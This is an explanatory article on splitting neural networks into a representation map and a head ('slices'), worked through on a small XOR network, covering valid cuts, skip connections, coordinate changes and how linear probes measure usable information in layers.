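# Slices of neural networks: splitting a model into an internal representation and a head

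## Layers, activations and a small example network

A neural network is a function that computes its output through a series of simple operations. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The intermediate results are also numbers, and anyone who has the network can record them. A slice cuts the computation at an intermediate point, splitting the network into two functions, one from the input to the intermediate numbers and one from those numbers to the output.

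Some researchers split networks this way to find out what information about the input is still present partway through. Others change the intermediate numbers to see how the output changes, join the first part of a network to a new second part, or delete pieces that seem to do little. All of this work relies on a few basic terms, which are easiest to learn on a network small enough to work out by hand.

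### Units and layers

The smallest part of a network is a unit. It takes some numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The unit then applies a fixed function to this sum, and the result is the unit's activation. In *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) call the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the simplest such function and perhaps the most common. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(s) = max(0, s). For example, ReLU(2) is 2 and ReLU(−1) is 0.

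A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, so a network with three layers computes f3(f2(f1(x))). Training compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter in the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), explains that the layers before the last one are called "hidden layers" because the training examples give the right output for the last layer but no right values for the layers before it. Training can therefore use the hidden layers in any way that brings the output closer to the target.

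Without the bend in the ReLU function, a stack of layers would collapse into a single layer, because multiplying by one set of weights and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by a suitable combined set. A single layer without the bend fails at some very easy tasks. One example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if x1 is 0 and fall if x1 is 1, but the formula w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b has only one weight for x2, which can't be both positive and negative. The best such a formula can do, measured by average squared error, is to set both weights to zero and output 0.5 every time. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early type of unit with a yes-or-no output, cannot compute XOR either.

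### The example network

One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. Take the same two inputs, with all four pairs equally likely, and three hidden units:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- z3 = ReLU(x1)

The output is a weighted sum of the three:

y = z1 − 2·z2 + 0·z3

For the input (1,1), the first unit gives ReLU(2) = 2, the second gives ReLU(1) = 1 and the third gives 1, so y = 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The other three cases work the same way.

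| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden units (z1, z2, z3) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 0 |

The last column is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts it twice to cancel the first unit's count of two. The third copies x1. Since the four input pairs are equally likely, the average of any quantity is the mean of its four values: 1 for z1, 1/4 for z2, and 1/2 for both z3 and y.

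The first two units and their output weights, 1 and −2, come from *Deep Feedforward Networks*. With only these two units, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both produce the hidden values (1,0), so the output layer cannot distinguish them. The third unit is an addition that keeps the two inputs distinct. Its output weight is zero, so it represents information that is present in a network's hidden layer but does not affect the output.

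For the input (0,0), ReLU raises the sum inside z2 from −1 to 0. It changes nothing else, because every other sum in the four cases is already zero or more. Without ReLU, the network would compute 2 − x1 − x2, which gives the outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the first would be wrong.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. At the input (1,1), raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 raises z1 to 2.01 and z2 to 1.01, and y goes from 0 to −0.01. The output falls as fast as x1 rises, so the gradient of y with respect to x1 is −1. At the input (0.3, 0.2), which never occurs in the task but to which the formulas still apply, the second unit stays at 0, and the same small increase in x1 raises y by 0.01. The gradient there is +1. A gradient describes a network only near one input, and it can change sign from one input to the next. It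 has no single value at (0,1), which lies exactly on the bend of z2, because y drops by 0.01 whether x1 goes up or down by that amount.

One can also take gradients with respect to hidden units. Raising z2 by 0.01 lowers y by 0.02, while raising z3 has no effect on y. Training uses a third kind of gradient, that of the error with respect to the weights. The standard method, gradient descent, computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that reduces the error. ReLU is popular partly because its slope is 1 for every positive sum, whereas older functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid flatten out for large sums. Training multiplies slopes from layer to layer, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that a product of slopes close to zero soon becomes too small to learn from.

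### Logits and transformers

The example network has a single output, which one can read directly. A network that chooses among many answers has one output for each, and these raw scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so softmax is used to turn the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the six logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. Adding the same amount to all six logits would not change the probabilities. They depend only on the differences between logits, so people who study networks often track one answer's logit minus another's.

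The large language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer of 2017). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Each block has two main parts, attention and a feedforward layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors that come from that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for instance, attention at "it" can draw on both "chicken" and "road". The feedforward layer handles each position separately and, like the example network, consists of weights, a ReLU and more weights.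 Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, a final set of weights turns the vector at each position into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token.

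### Why look at the middle column

The first and last columns of the table describe the task completely, and for many purposes they are all that anyone needs. They leave open how the network gets from one to the other. Here is a different network for the same task, with two hidden units:

- a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = a1 + a2

Its outputs for the four inputs are again 0, 1, 1 and 0, and its hidden values are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). This network checks whether either input exceeds the other, without counting anything. Its hidden layer gives the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) identical values, whereas in the example network the values for these two inputs are the furthest apart. The example network's hidden values therefore still show whether both inputs were 1, but this network's do not. Comparing the networks' outputs on the four inputs cannot reveal this difference. The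 difference can also lead to different outputs on new inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the example network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0.

Gradient descent could reach either of these solutions or many others. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the solution it reaches depends on the random initial weights and rarely consists of whole numbers. The course lesson *Representation Learning* adds that perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's hidden layer places examples of the same class close together. In the example network, the hidden values for (0,0) are at distance 1 from those for (0,1), which has a different output, but at distance 2.4 from those for (1,1), which has the same output.

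*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it over all positions produces the picture, which is a full record of the network's behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment that evolved networks in an open-ended search with no fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Because every hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, they could draw each unit as a picture and see how the image came together. In the evolved network, the units largely corresponded to separate, reusable parts of the design. The trained network had what the paper calls a fractured entangled representation, in which single ideas are scattered over disconnected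 pieces and unrelated ideas interfere with one another. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations of its image. Since the behaviour of both networks is known in full, this is strong evidence that networks with identical behaviour can work very differently inside. The paper raises the hypothesis that large models have the same kind of representation as the trained network, but results from networks that each draw a single picture cannot settle this.

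For large models, the motive is partly safety. Elhage and colleagues point out that developers and users keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, in models that finished training years before. Nobody can try every input to a language model. If researchers could work out a model's internal computation, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program, they might anticipate some problems before an input happens to reveal them. The paper made only a modest start, studying transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward parts.

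Even with the middle column, more than one explanation can fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same "exactly one" task. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and test each against the field's usual standards. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found many that made no errors, and for each one there were several consistent ways to read its units as logical operations. They then took two different algorithms for the task and checked whether changing the network's internal values had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one place in the network.

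How worrying this is depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that it may be enough for an explanation to predict what the network will do, or to let people control it, in which case several explanations can be good at once. Finding the one way the network really computes its answer requires stricter tests than the usual ones.

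## What a slice is and where a network can be cut

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, named the split of a network into two functions a slice and gave it an exact definition. A slice of a network f is a pair of functions ⟨g, h⟩ with

h: X → Z, g: Z → R, f = g ∘ h

Here X is the set of possible inputs, Z the set of possible internal values and R the real numbers. The sign ∘ chains two functions: (g ∘ h)(x) means g(h(x)), so h runs first even though it stands second. The function h is the representation map, its result z = h(x) is the internal representation of the input x, and g is the head. For the example network:

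- h(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1 + x2), ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), ReLU(x1))
- g(z1, z2, z3) = z1 − 2·z2 + 0·z3

Leino and colleagues wanted to explain the decisions of image classifiers by their internal units instead of by pixels. The function g takes the values of these units as inputs, so it can be used to compute what happens when z2 changes and z1 stays the same. This can't be done with f, whose only inputs are pixels. The definition gives g a single number as output because the paper explains one number at a time, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". Nothing else depends on this restriction, and elsewhere in the paper g returns the scores for all classes.

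Every network has two trivial slices. If h returns its input unchanged, the representation is the input and g is the whole network. If g returns its input unchanged, the representation is the output and h is the whole network. A network with three layers, f3(f2(f1(x))), also has the slices ⟨f3 ∘ f2, f1⟩ and ⟨f3, f2 ∘ f1⟩. Moving the cut one layer later moves a layer from the head to the representation map. A cut can also fall inside a layer. In the example network, a cut between the weighted sums and ReLU gives the input (0,0) the representation (0, −1, 0), and the head then begins with ReLU.

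### Slices in software and under other letters

The researchers who wrote the 2018 paper also created TruLens, a software library in which a user builds a slice from two cuts. TruEra, which publishes TruLens, names the paper as a key source of the library's ideas. According to the documentation page *Slices*, a cut specifies one or more layers and whether to take their input or output values. The first cut marks the output of h, and the second marks the output of g.

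The second cut lets us explain a quantity other than the program's final output. For example, many classifiers end with softmax. Placing the second cut at the logits leaves softmax out, so f becomes the function from the input to the logits. By default, the first cut is at the model's input and the second is at its output, which gives the trivial slice where h is the identity. TruLens' guide *Attribution Parameterization* uses "slice" for the part of the network between the two cuts, which differs slightly from the paper's use of the term for the pair of functions. Since August 2024, this code has had its own package, TruLens-Explain, and the name TruLens has referred to a tool for evaluating language model applications (TruLens, 2024).

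Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used the split before it had this name. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, they studied how a classifier's output depends on human concepts such as "striped", writing f for the first part, with the layer's number as a subscript, and h for the head. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) wrote f(x) = h(g(x)) in *FastCAV*, a faster version of the same technique. The 2018 definition has these letters the other way round, with h as the first part and g as the head, so readers have to check which part each letter refers to. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) called the head the "suffix model" in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*.

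### When a cut is valid

A cut is valid when every path from the input to the output passes through the exposed values, which then serve as the representation. If a path bypasses them, the head is missing an input it needs.

The simplest case is a step that adds its result to its own input, as the parts of a transformer do:

y = x + F(x)

Let y = x + F(x), where F(x) = ReLU(x − 1). F(x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but y is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. No head can compute y from F(x) alone, so F(x) is not the representation of any slice. The pair (x, F(x)) is the representation of a slice whose head adds the two numbers. x alone, taken just before the step, and the sum x + F(x), taken just after it, are also representations of slices.

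Leino and colleagues used the same technique in a proof to construct a slice that singles out one unit. Their representation consists of the whole input and that unit's value, and the head recomputes all the other units from the input. For z2 in the example network, the representation is (x1, x2, z2) and the head is ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·z2.

A general way to find valid cuts is to list the network's operations so that each comes after the ones whose results it uses, draw a line anywhere in the list, and collect every value from above the line that some operation below it uses. If the order is x1, x2, z1, z2, z3, y, a line after z1 gives x1, x2 and z1, and a line after z3 gives the three hidden units. In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) also require a cut to hold everything needed to continue the computation exactly. They retrain pieces of a network between cuts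 to test whether the finished network could have been better, so a missing value would spoil their comparison.

Some of the values on the list are easy to forget. A transformer needs its mask, which determines which tokens attention may use. A mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its feedforward parts for each token, needs the record of which parts were selected. A slice divides the computation but not the weights, so h and g can share weights. For example, a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step of a sequence, so if it is cut between two steps, changing the weights in h also changes g.

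The path condition is stricter than the equation f = g ∘ h. In the example network, z2 alone satisfies neither, because the inputs (0,0) and (0,1) both give z2 = 0 but have different outputs. The value z1 alone fails the path condition, since the output also depends on z2 through a separate path, but it satisfies the equation. For every input, z2 equals ReLU(z1 − 1), so z1 − 2·ReLU(z1 − 1) always gives the right output. This function is not part of the network, and finding it took some algebra with the weights. Leino and colleagues describe a slice as a partition of the network into two parts, which excludes such cases. When the path condition holds, the rest of the network serves as the head, whatever the weights are.

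### Transformers and long skip connections

Each attention or feedforward part of a transformer computes x + F(x), where x is the residual stream. The residual stream at all positions, taken between any two of these parts, is therefore a valid cut, as long as the mask and the token positions are also kept. If each word in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" is one token with a vector of 512 numbers, this representation has 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers.

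The vector at a single position is usually not enough to determine the network's prediction. Suppose two texts produce the same vector at "it" after some block but different vectors at "chicken". Attention in the next block can carry information from "chicken" to "it", so the predictions can differ. But no attention follows the last block, so the vector at the last position there is enough to determine the prediction for the next token.

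The output of a single block, meaning the amount it adds to the stream, does not qualify either. It is the F(x) of the earlier example, and the running total x bypasses it. The same is true of the output of an attention or feedforward part. Researchers can study any of these values, but they also need the stream to run the rest of the model.

Other networks have connections that skip much further. U-Net, a design for processing images, shrinks a picture through several stages and then enlarges it again, and its skip connections carry the results of early stages directly to late ones. According to Yeganegi and colleagues, a valid cut has to include every skip connection still in use at that point, along with the layer's own values. If U-Net is cut at the small layer in the middle, the full representation can therefore be much larger than that layer.

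Software that treats a network as a plain list of layers can mishandle skip connections. If it cuts just before the step y = x + F(x) and runs the remaining layers in order, it computes F(x) without adding x. With F(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x = 2, it returns 1 instead of 3.

Hong and colleagues' tool searches for small changes to an image that alter a classifier's decision. It ranks internal units by their effect on the output to choose where to search first. For networks with a single path, the tool treats everything after each layer as a separate model and computes the scores from that. Splitting other networks this way can break skip connections, so the tool keeps them whole. For these, it uses a score that takes less compute. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a unit by the difference between the unit's value and its average. This score lacks the mathematical guarantees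 of the first, which the researchers accept because the scores only set the order of the search.

Skip connections also cause trouble when engineers divide a network's operations into groups for a chip to run. *Applying Graph Explanation to Operator Fusion* (2025) points out that removing one connection may not split a group, because a skip connection still joins the two sides. Its method numbers the operations in order, finds the skip connections that span the removed one, and removes them too. In image networks such as EfficientNet, some skip connections lie inside others, so the search has to repeat.

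### Values that h never produces

A head accepts any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not some input produces it. In the example network, no input produces the values (2, 0, 1), whether in the table of four inputs or outside it, because z1 = 2 requires x1 + x2 = 2, which makes z2 equal to 1. Given these values, the head still returns 2 − 2·0 = 2. The whole network never outputs more than 1, because its output rises from 0 to 1 as x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 1 and then falls.

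Training checks only the output of the whole network, so it tests the head only on values that h produces. Compare the head g with another one:

g*(z) = z1 − 2·ReLU(z1 − 1)

The two agree on every value that h can produce, so joining either to h gives exactly the same network. But for (2, 0, 1), g returns 2 and g* returns 0. No training example could show which is correct, because the task has no correct answer there. In larger networks, h's outputs also fill only part of the available space, and Leino and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour away from its usual data is unpredictable, so they require their measure of a unit's influence to depend only on how the model behaves on the chosen inputs.

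Such values arise easily in practice. Hong and colleagues' method for single-path networks scores a unit by keeping some of a layer's values from one input and filling in the rest from other inputs. Taking z1 and z3 from the input (1,1) and z2 from the input (0,1) gives (2, 0, 1). The head g then outputs 2, which correctly reflects that g depends on z2 to cancel the count in z1, but no input makes the whole network output 2.

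Replacing part of a network has a similar effect. When Yeganegi and colleagues retrain an early piece, the later pieces receive values that differ from the ones they received before. One of their remedies is to train each new piece on what the new piece before it actually produces, instead of on stored values from the old network. They also give a limit on how far the errors can grow. For two pieces in a row, the error at the end is at most

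δ2 + L·δ1

where δ1 and δ2 are the errors that each piece introduces, and L is the largest factor by which the second piece can magnify a difference in its input. For the example network's head, L is the square root of 1² + 2², or about 2.24. An error of size 0.1 in the hidden values can therefore move the output by at most about 0.22. With many pieces the factors multiply, and the limit can become too large to be of use. Even a small limit shows only that the output stays close to the original one. It does not make an unfamiliar value of z any more meaningful.

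### The choice of coordinates

The function f also leaves open which numbers represent an input at the cut. Let A be any invertible function on the internal values, meaning one that another function, A⁻¹, can undo. Then

f = (g ∘ A⁻¹) ∘ (A ∘ h)

The new representation map computes z as before and then transforms it with A. The new head undoes this and then continues as before. The two steps cancel, so the network still gives the same output for each input, although every number in between may change.

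In the example network, take these new coordinates:

- u1 = z1 − 2·z2
- u2 = z2
- u3 = z3

To undo the change, compute z1 = u1 + 2·u2. The head becomes (u1 + 2·u2) − 2·u2, which is just u1.

| Input (x1, x2) | Old values (z1, z2, z3) | New values (u1, u2, u3) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
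| (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |

In the new coordinates, the head outputs the first value and does not use the other two. Whether the second coordinate affects the output therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even though z2 and u2 are equal for every input. Raising z2 by 0.01 while z1 stays fixed lowers the output by 0.02. Raising u2 by 0.01 while u1 stays fixed leaves the output unchanged, because z1 has to rise by 0.02 to keep u1 fixed, and that cancels the effect of raising z2.

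Leino and colleagues call two slices equivalent for a given unit if the unit has the same value in both for every input, and if replacing that value with any other number has the same effect on the output in both. The slices with representations (z1, z2, z3) and (x1, x2, z2) are equivalent for z2. With the input (1,1), for instance, setting z2 to 0 gives an output of 2 in either slice. The old and new coordinates in the table satisfy only the first condition, so a measure of influence can give z2 and u2 different scores without being inconsistent.

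Distances change too. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1), which both give output 0, were 2.4 apart and are 1.4 apart in the new coordinates. Dividing u2 and u3 by ten as well shrinks the distance to 0.14. Any invertible change preserves some properties, such as which inputs share the same representation. If A only forms weighted sums, as it does here, any weighted sum of the old values is also a weighted sum of the new ones.

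In a layer like this one, there is some reason to treat z1, z2 and z3 as the network's real units and the new coordinates as an artificial mixture. ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, and u1 could not be the output of a ReLU, since it is −1 for the input (2,1). This reason does not apply to a transformer's residual stream, because the parts of the model read from the stream and write to it through weights, and one can build a change of coordinates into those weights.

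Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by applying a random rotation to the stream of a trained language model. They first gave the model a normalisation step that rescales the vectors in a way rotation does not affect. They then multiplied the weights that read from the stream by the rotation, and those that write to it by the reverse. The model's average error was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed after it. Retraining the model from a different random start changed the error much more.

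The same researchers found that training nevertheless favours some coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large values would tend to spread over many of them. The researchers then trained models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values still appeared in the coordinates the layers compute in. The researchers suspect that the cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, though they had not ruled out other causes. The coordinates of a trained model can thus reflect how it was trained, even though its outputs do not depend on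 the choice of coordinates. SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, uses this freedom to rotate the stream before it deletes coordinates.

### Other meanings of "slice" and "head"

In software engineering, a slice is the set of a program's statements that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen point, an idea Mark Weiser introduced in 1981. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to neural networks. Almost every unit in a network affects every output, so the paper's tool keeps only the units and connections with larger effects. It records each unit's average activation over the training data, measures how far the activations for the inputs of interest differ from those averages, and works backwards from the chosen outputs to find the units that contributed most. In the example network, such a method would keep z1 and z2 and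 drop z3, whose output weight is zero. The result is a thinner network that still runs from input to output, whereas ⟨g, h⟩ keeps every unit and divides the network crosswise.

Circuits and subnetworks are also lengthwise selections. Méloux and colleagues found parts that can each do the "exactly one" task alone, and these are subnetworks, not slices. Some recent methods go further and divide a network into components without regard to its layers.

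People who work with data use "slice" to mean a group of examples. Snorkel AI's documentation page for *snorkelai.sdk.develop.Slice* defines a slice as a logical subset of the datapoints in a dataset. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for checking vision models, finds such groups of images and displays the share of false positives and false negatives in each. In this sense, the two inputs with x1 = 1 would be a slice of the example network's data. In programming, a slice can also be a selection from an array of numbers, and TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, has a Slice object for making such selections. One position's vector from the residual stream is a slice in the programming sense, but usually not a valid cut.

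"Head" is also ambiguous. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a block, each with its own weights. The block combines their results using another set of weights and adds the output to the residual stream. The head g of a slice is everything after the cut, so if the cut comes early in a transformer, g contains many attention heads.

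## What a probe on a layer shows

A slice gives access to the internal representation z = h(x), which in most networks is a long list of numbers without labels. To find out what information the list contains, researchers often train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from it. If a probe on a middle layer of a language model can tell nouns from verbs, that layer's numbers must contain information that distinguishes them. Researchers disagree about how much more one can conclude, and the answer depends largely on how powerful the probe is.

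### Training a probe

The standard probe is linear. For a property with several possible values, such as the part of speech of a word, it computes

p = softmax(W·z + b)

Here W holds one weight for each pair of a unit and a possible value, b holds one bias for each value, and p is the resulting list of probabilities. To train the probe, a researcher runs the trained network on examples whose property is known, records z for each, and adjusts W and b to raise the probabilities of the correct values. The network's weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples not used to train it. For a numerical property, such as an object's position, the probe is the formula W·z + b, and the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

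Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers at about the same time as two other groups began using it on language models. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They chose linear probes because the last layer of a classifier is itself linear, which means the earlier layers have to arrange the examples so that a linear formula can sort them. A linear probe is also easy to train well, since its error has no local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in.

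The first test used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with probes before and after every operation. Before training, when the layers still had random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% deeper in the network, with most of the gain at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at almost every operation. In ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on photographs, the probe's error fell from 99% on the pixels to 31% after the last block.

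The first layers of another image network, Inception v3, have a few million units, so a single probe on one of them can take up several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore kept a random subset of the units there, and in ResNet-50 they averaged each type of feature over the whole image. They also shrank the input because a probe with too many weights can fit even random labels, which makes its score on the training examples meaningless.

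### Present, easy to read, used

In the example network, the best linear probe for "exactly one" on the input outputs 0.5 every time, so its R² is 0. A linear probe on the hidden layer succeeds, because "exactly one" equals z1 − 2·z2. It can also recover x1 by copying z3, and x2 by computing z1 − z3.

These results support different claims about what a layer contains, what is easy to read from it, and what the head computes. The hidden layer holds x1 in unit z3, where it is easy to read, but the head does not use z3. "Exactly one" is also easy to read from the hidden layer, and the head computes it. The raw input contains "exactly one" too, since the two inputs determine it, but it is not easy to read there.

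A probe's accuracy gives direct evidence about whether a layer's representation contains certain information and how easily that information can be read out. It does not directly show whether the model's head uses the information, because the probe takes the head's place. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and run the model's own head on the result.

### Why layers lose information but get easier to read

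Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If T is a property of the input, the mutual information between T and the representation is

I(T; z) = H(T) − H(T | z)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The unit is the bit, the amount in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. The network computes z from x alone, so z cannot reveal anything about T that x does not:

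I(T; z) ≤ I(T; x)

By the data-processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer it is computed from. This seems to conflict with probe results, which usually improve in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio resolve the conflict with the example of a photograph that may show a lion. The image file, printed as rows of code, contains at least as much information as the picture on a screen, but a person can quickly recognize a lion only in the picture. Similarly, a network may lose some information as it puts the rest into a more convenient form.

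For language models, it is doubtful that information about the input is lost at all. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives different texts different vectors at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Some weights separate the two texts, so the function isn't zero for all weights, and random starting weights separate them with probability one. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

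The researchers also looked for exceptions by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from the vectors at all its positions. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can try candidates for the first token until one gives the right vector, then do the same for the second, and so on. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking an average of 28 seconds per text.

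The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. It treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Rounding made little difference in practice, since models with weights rounded to four bits still produced no identical vectors. The proof does not cover image models, and it does not make the vector at a single position a valid cut.

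If the theorem holds, the vector at a text's last token contains every property that the text determines. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failed probe does not show that information is missing. A successful probe is also no evidence that the information is present, since the theorem already guarantees it. The probe can only show that the property is easy to read from the vector, and ease of reading needs its own measure.

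Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They start from encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, an intercepted message reveals the enemy's plans as fully as the original text would, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it reveals almost nothing. Their measure therefore depends on a set V of allowed predictors:

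H_V(T | z) = the smallest average of −log q(T | z) over all predictors q in V

I_V(z → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | z)

The term −log q(T | z) is small when the predictor gives the true value a high probability. H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that are not given z. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with fixed error variance, I_V equals R² times the variance of T, so a linear probe's R² measures usable information.

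Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, disagrees because processing only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in wording, since the inequality assumes a reader with no computational limits.

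The example network shows both trends. Each row below is computed from the one above it, and V contains the linear probes.

| Values the probe reads | Bits about the input | Usable bits about "exactly one" | Usable bits about x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| z1, z2, z3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| z1, z2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Information about the input never increases from one row to the next, but usable information about "exactly one" rises from zero to one bit at the hidden layer. Usable information about x1 falls to zero by the output.

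### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The set V has to be small, because a powerful probe can compute the answer itself, and its accuracy then doesn't show what the layer has computed. For example, a probe with its own hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute "exactly one" from the example network's raw input with 100% accuracy, just as the network does. The same can happen on any layer that preserves enough of the input.

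Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their main experiment used ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" was labelled a verb, every "cat" counted as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

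| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score nearly the same on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any set of labels, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised 71% of the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

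Simple probes also miss some information. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo holds some information about grammar in a form that the simplest probe can't read. A probe's score therefore depends on the probe as well as on the representation it is given.

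Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole approach. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation contains, they argue, one should always use the best probe available. Any probe q gives a lower limit:

I(T; z) ≥ H(T) − (average of −log q(T | z))

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe gives a lower limit on how much information a representation contains about a task. A better probe raises this limit and brings it closer to the true amount, so restricting the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. If no two sentences get the same vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for one class of models, the representation contains exactly as much information about parts of speech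 as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubt that it makes sense to probe for the amount of information, and they call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

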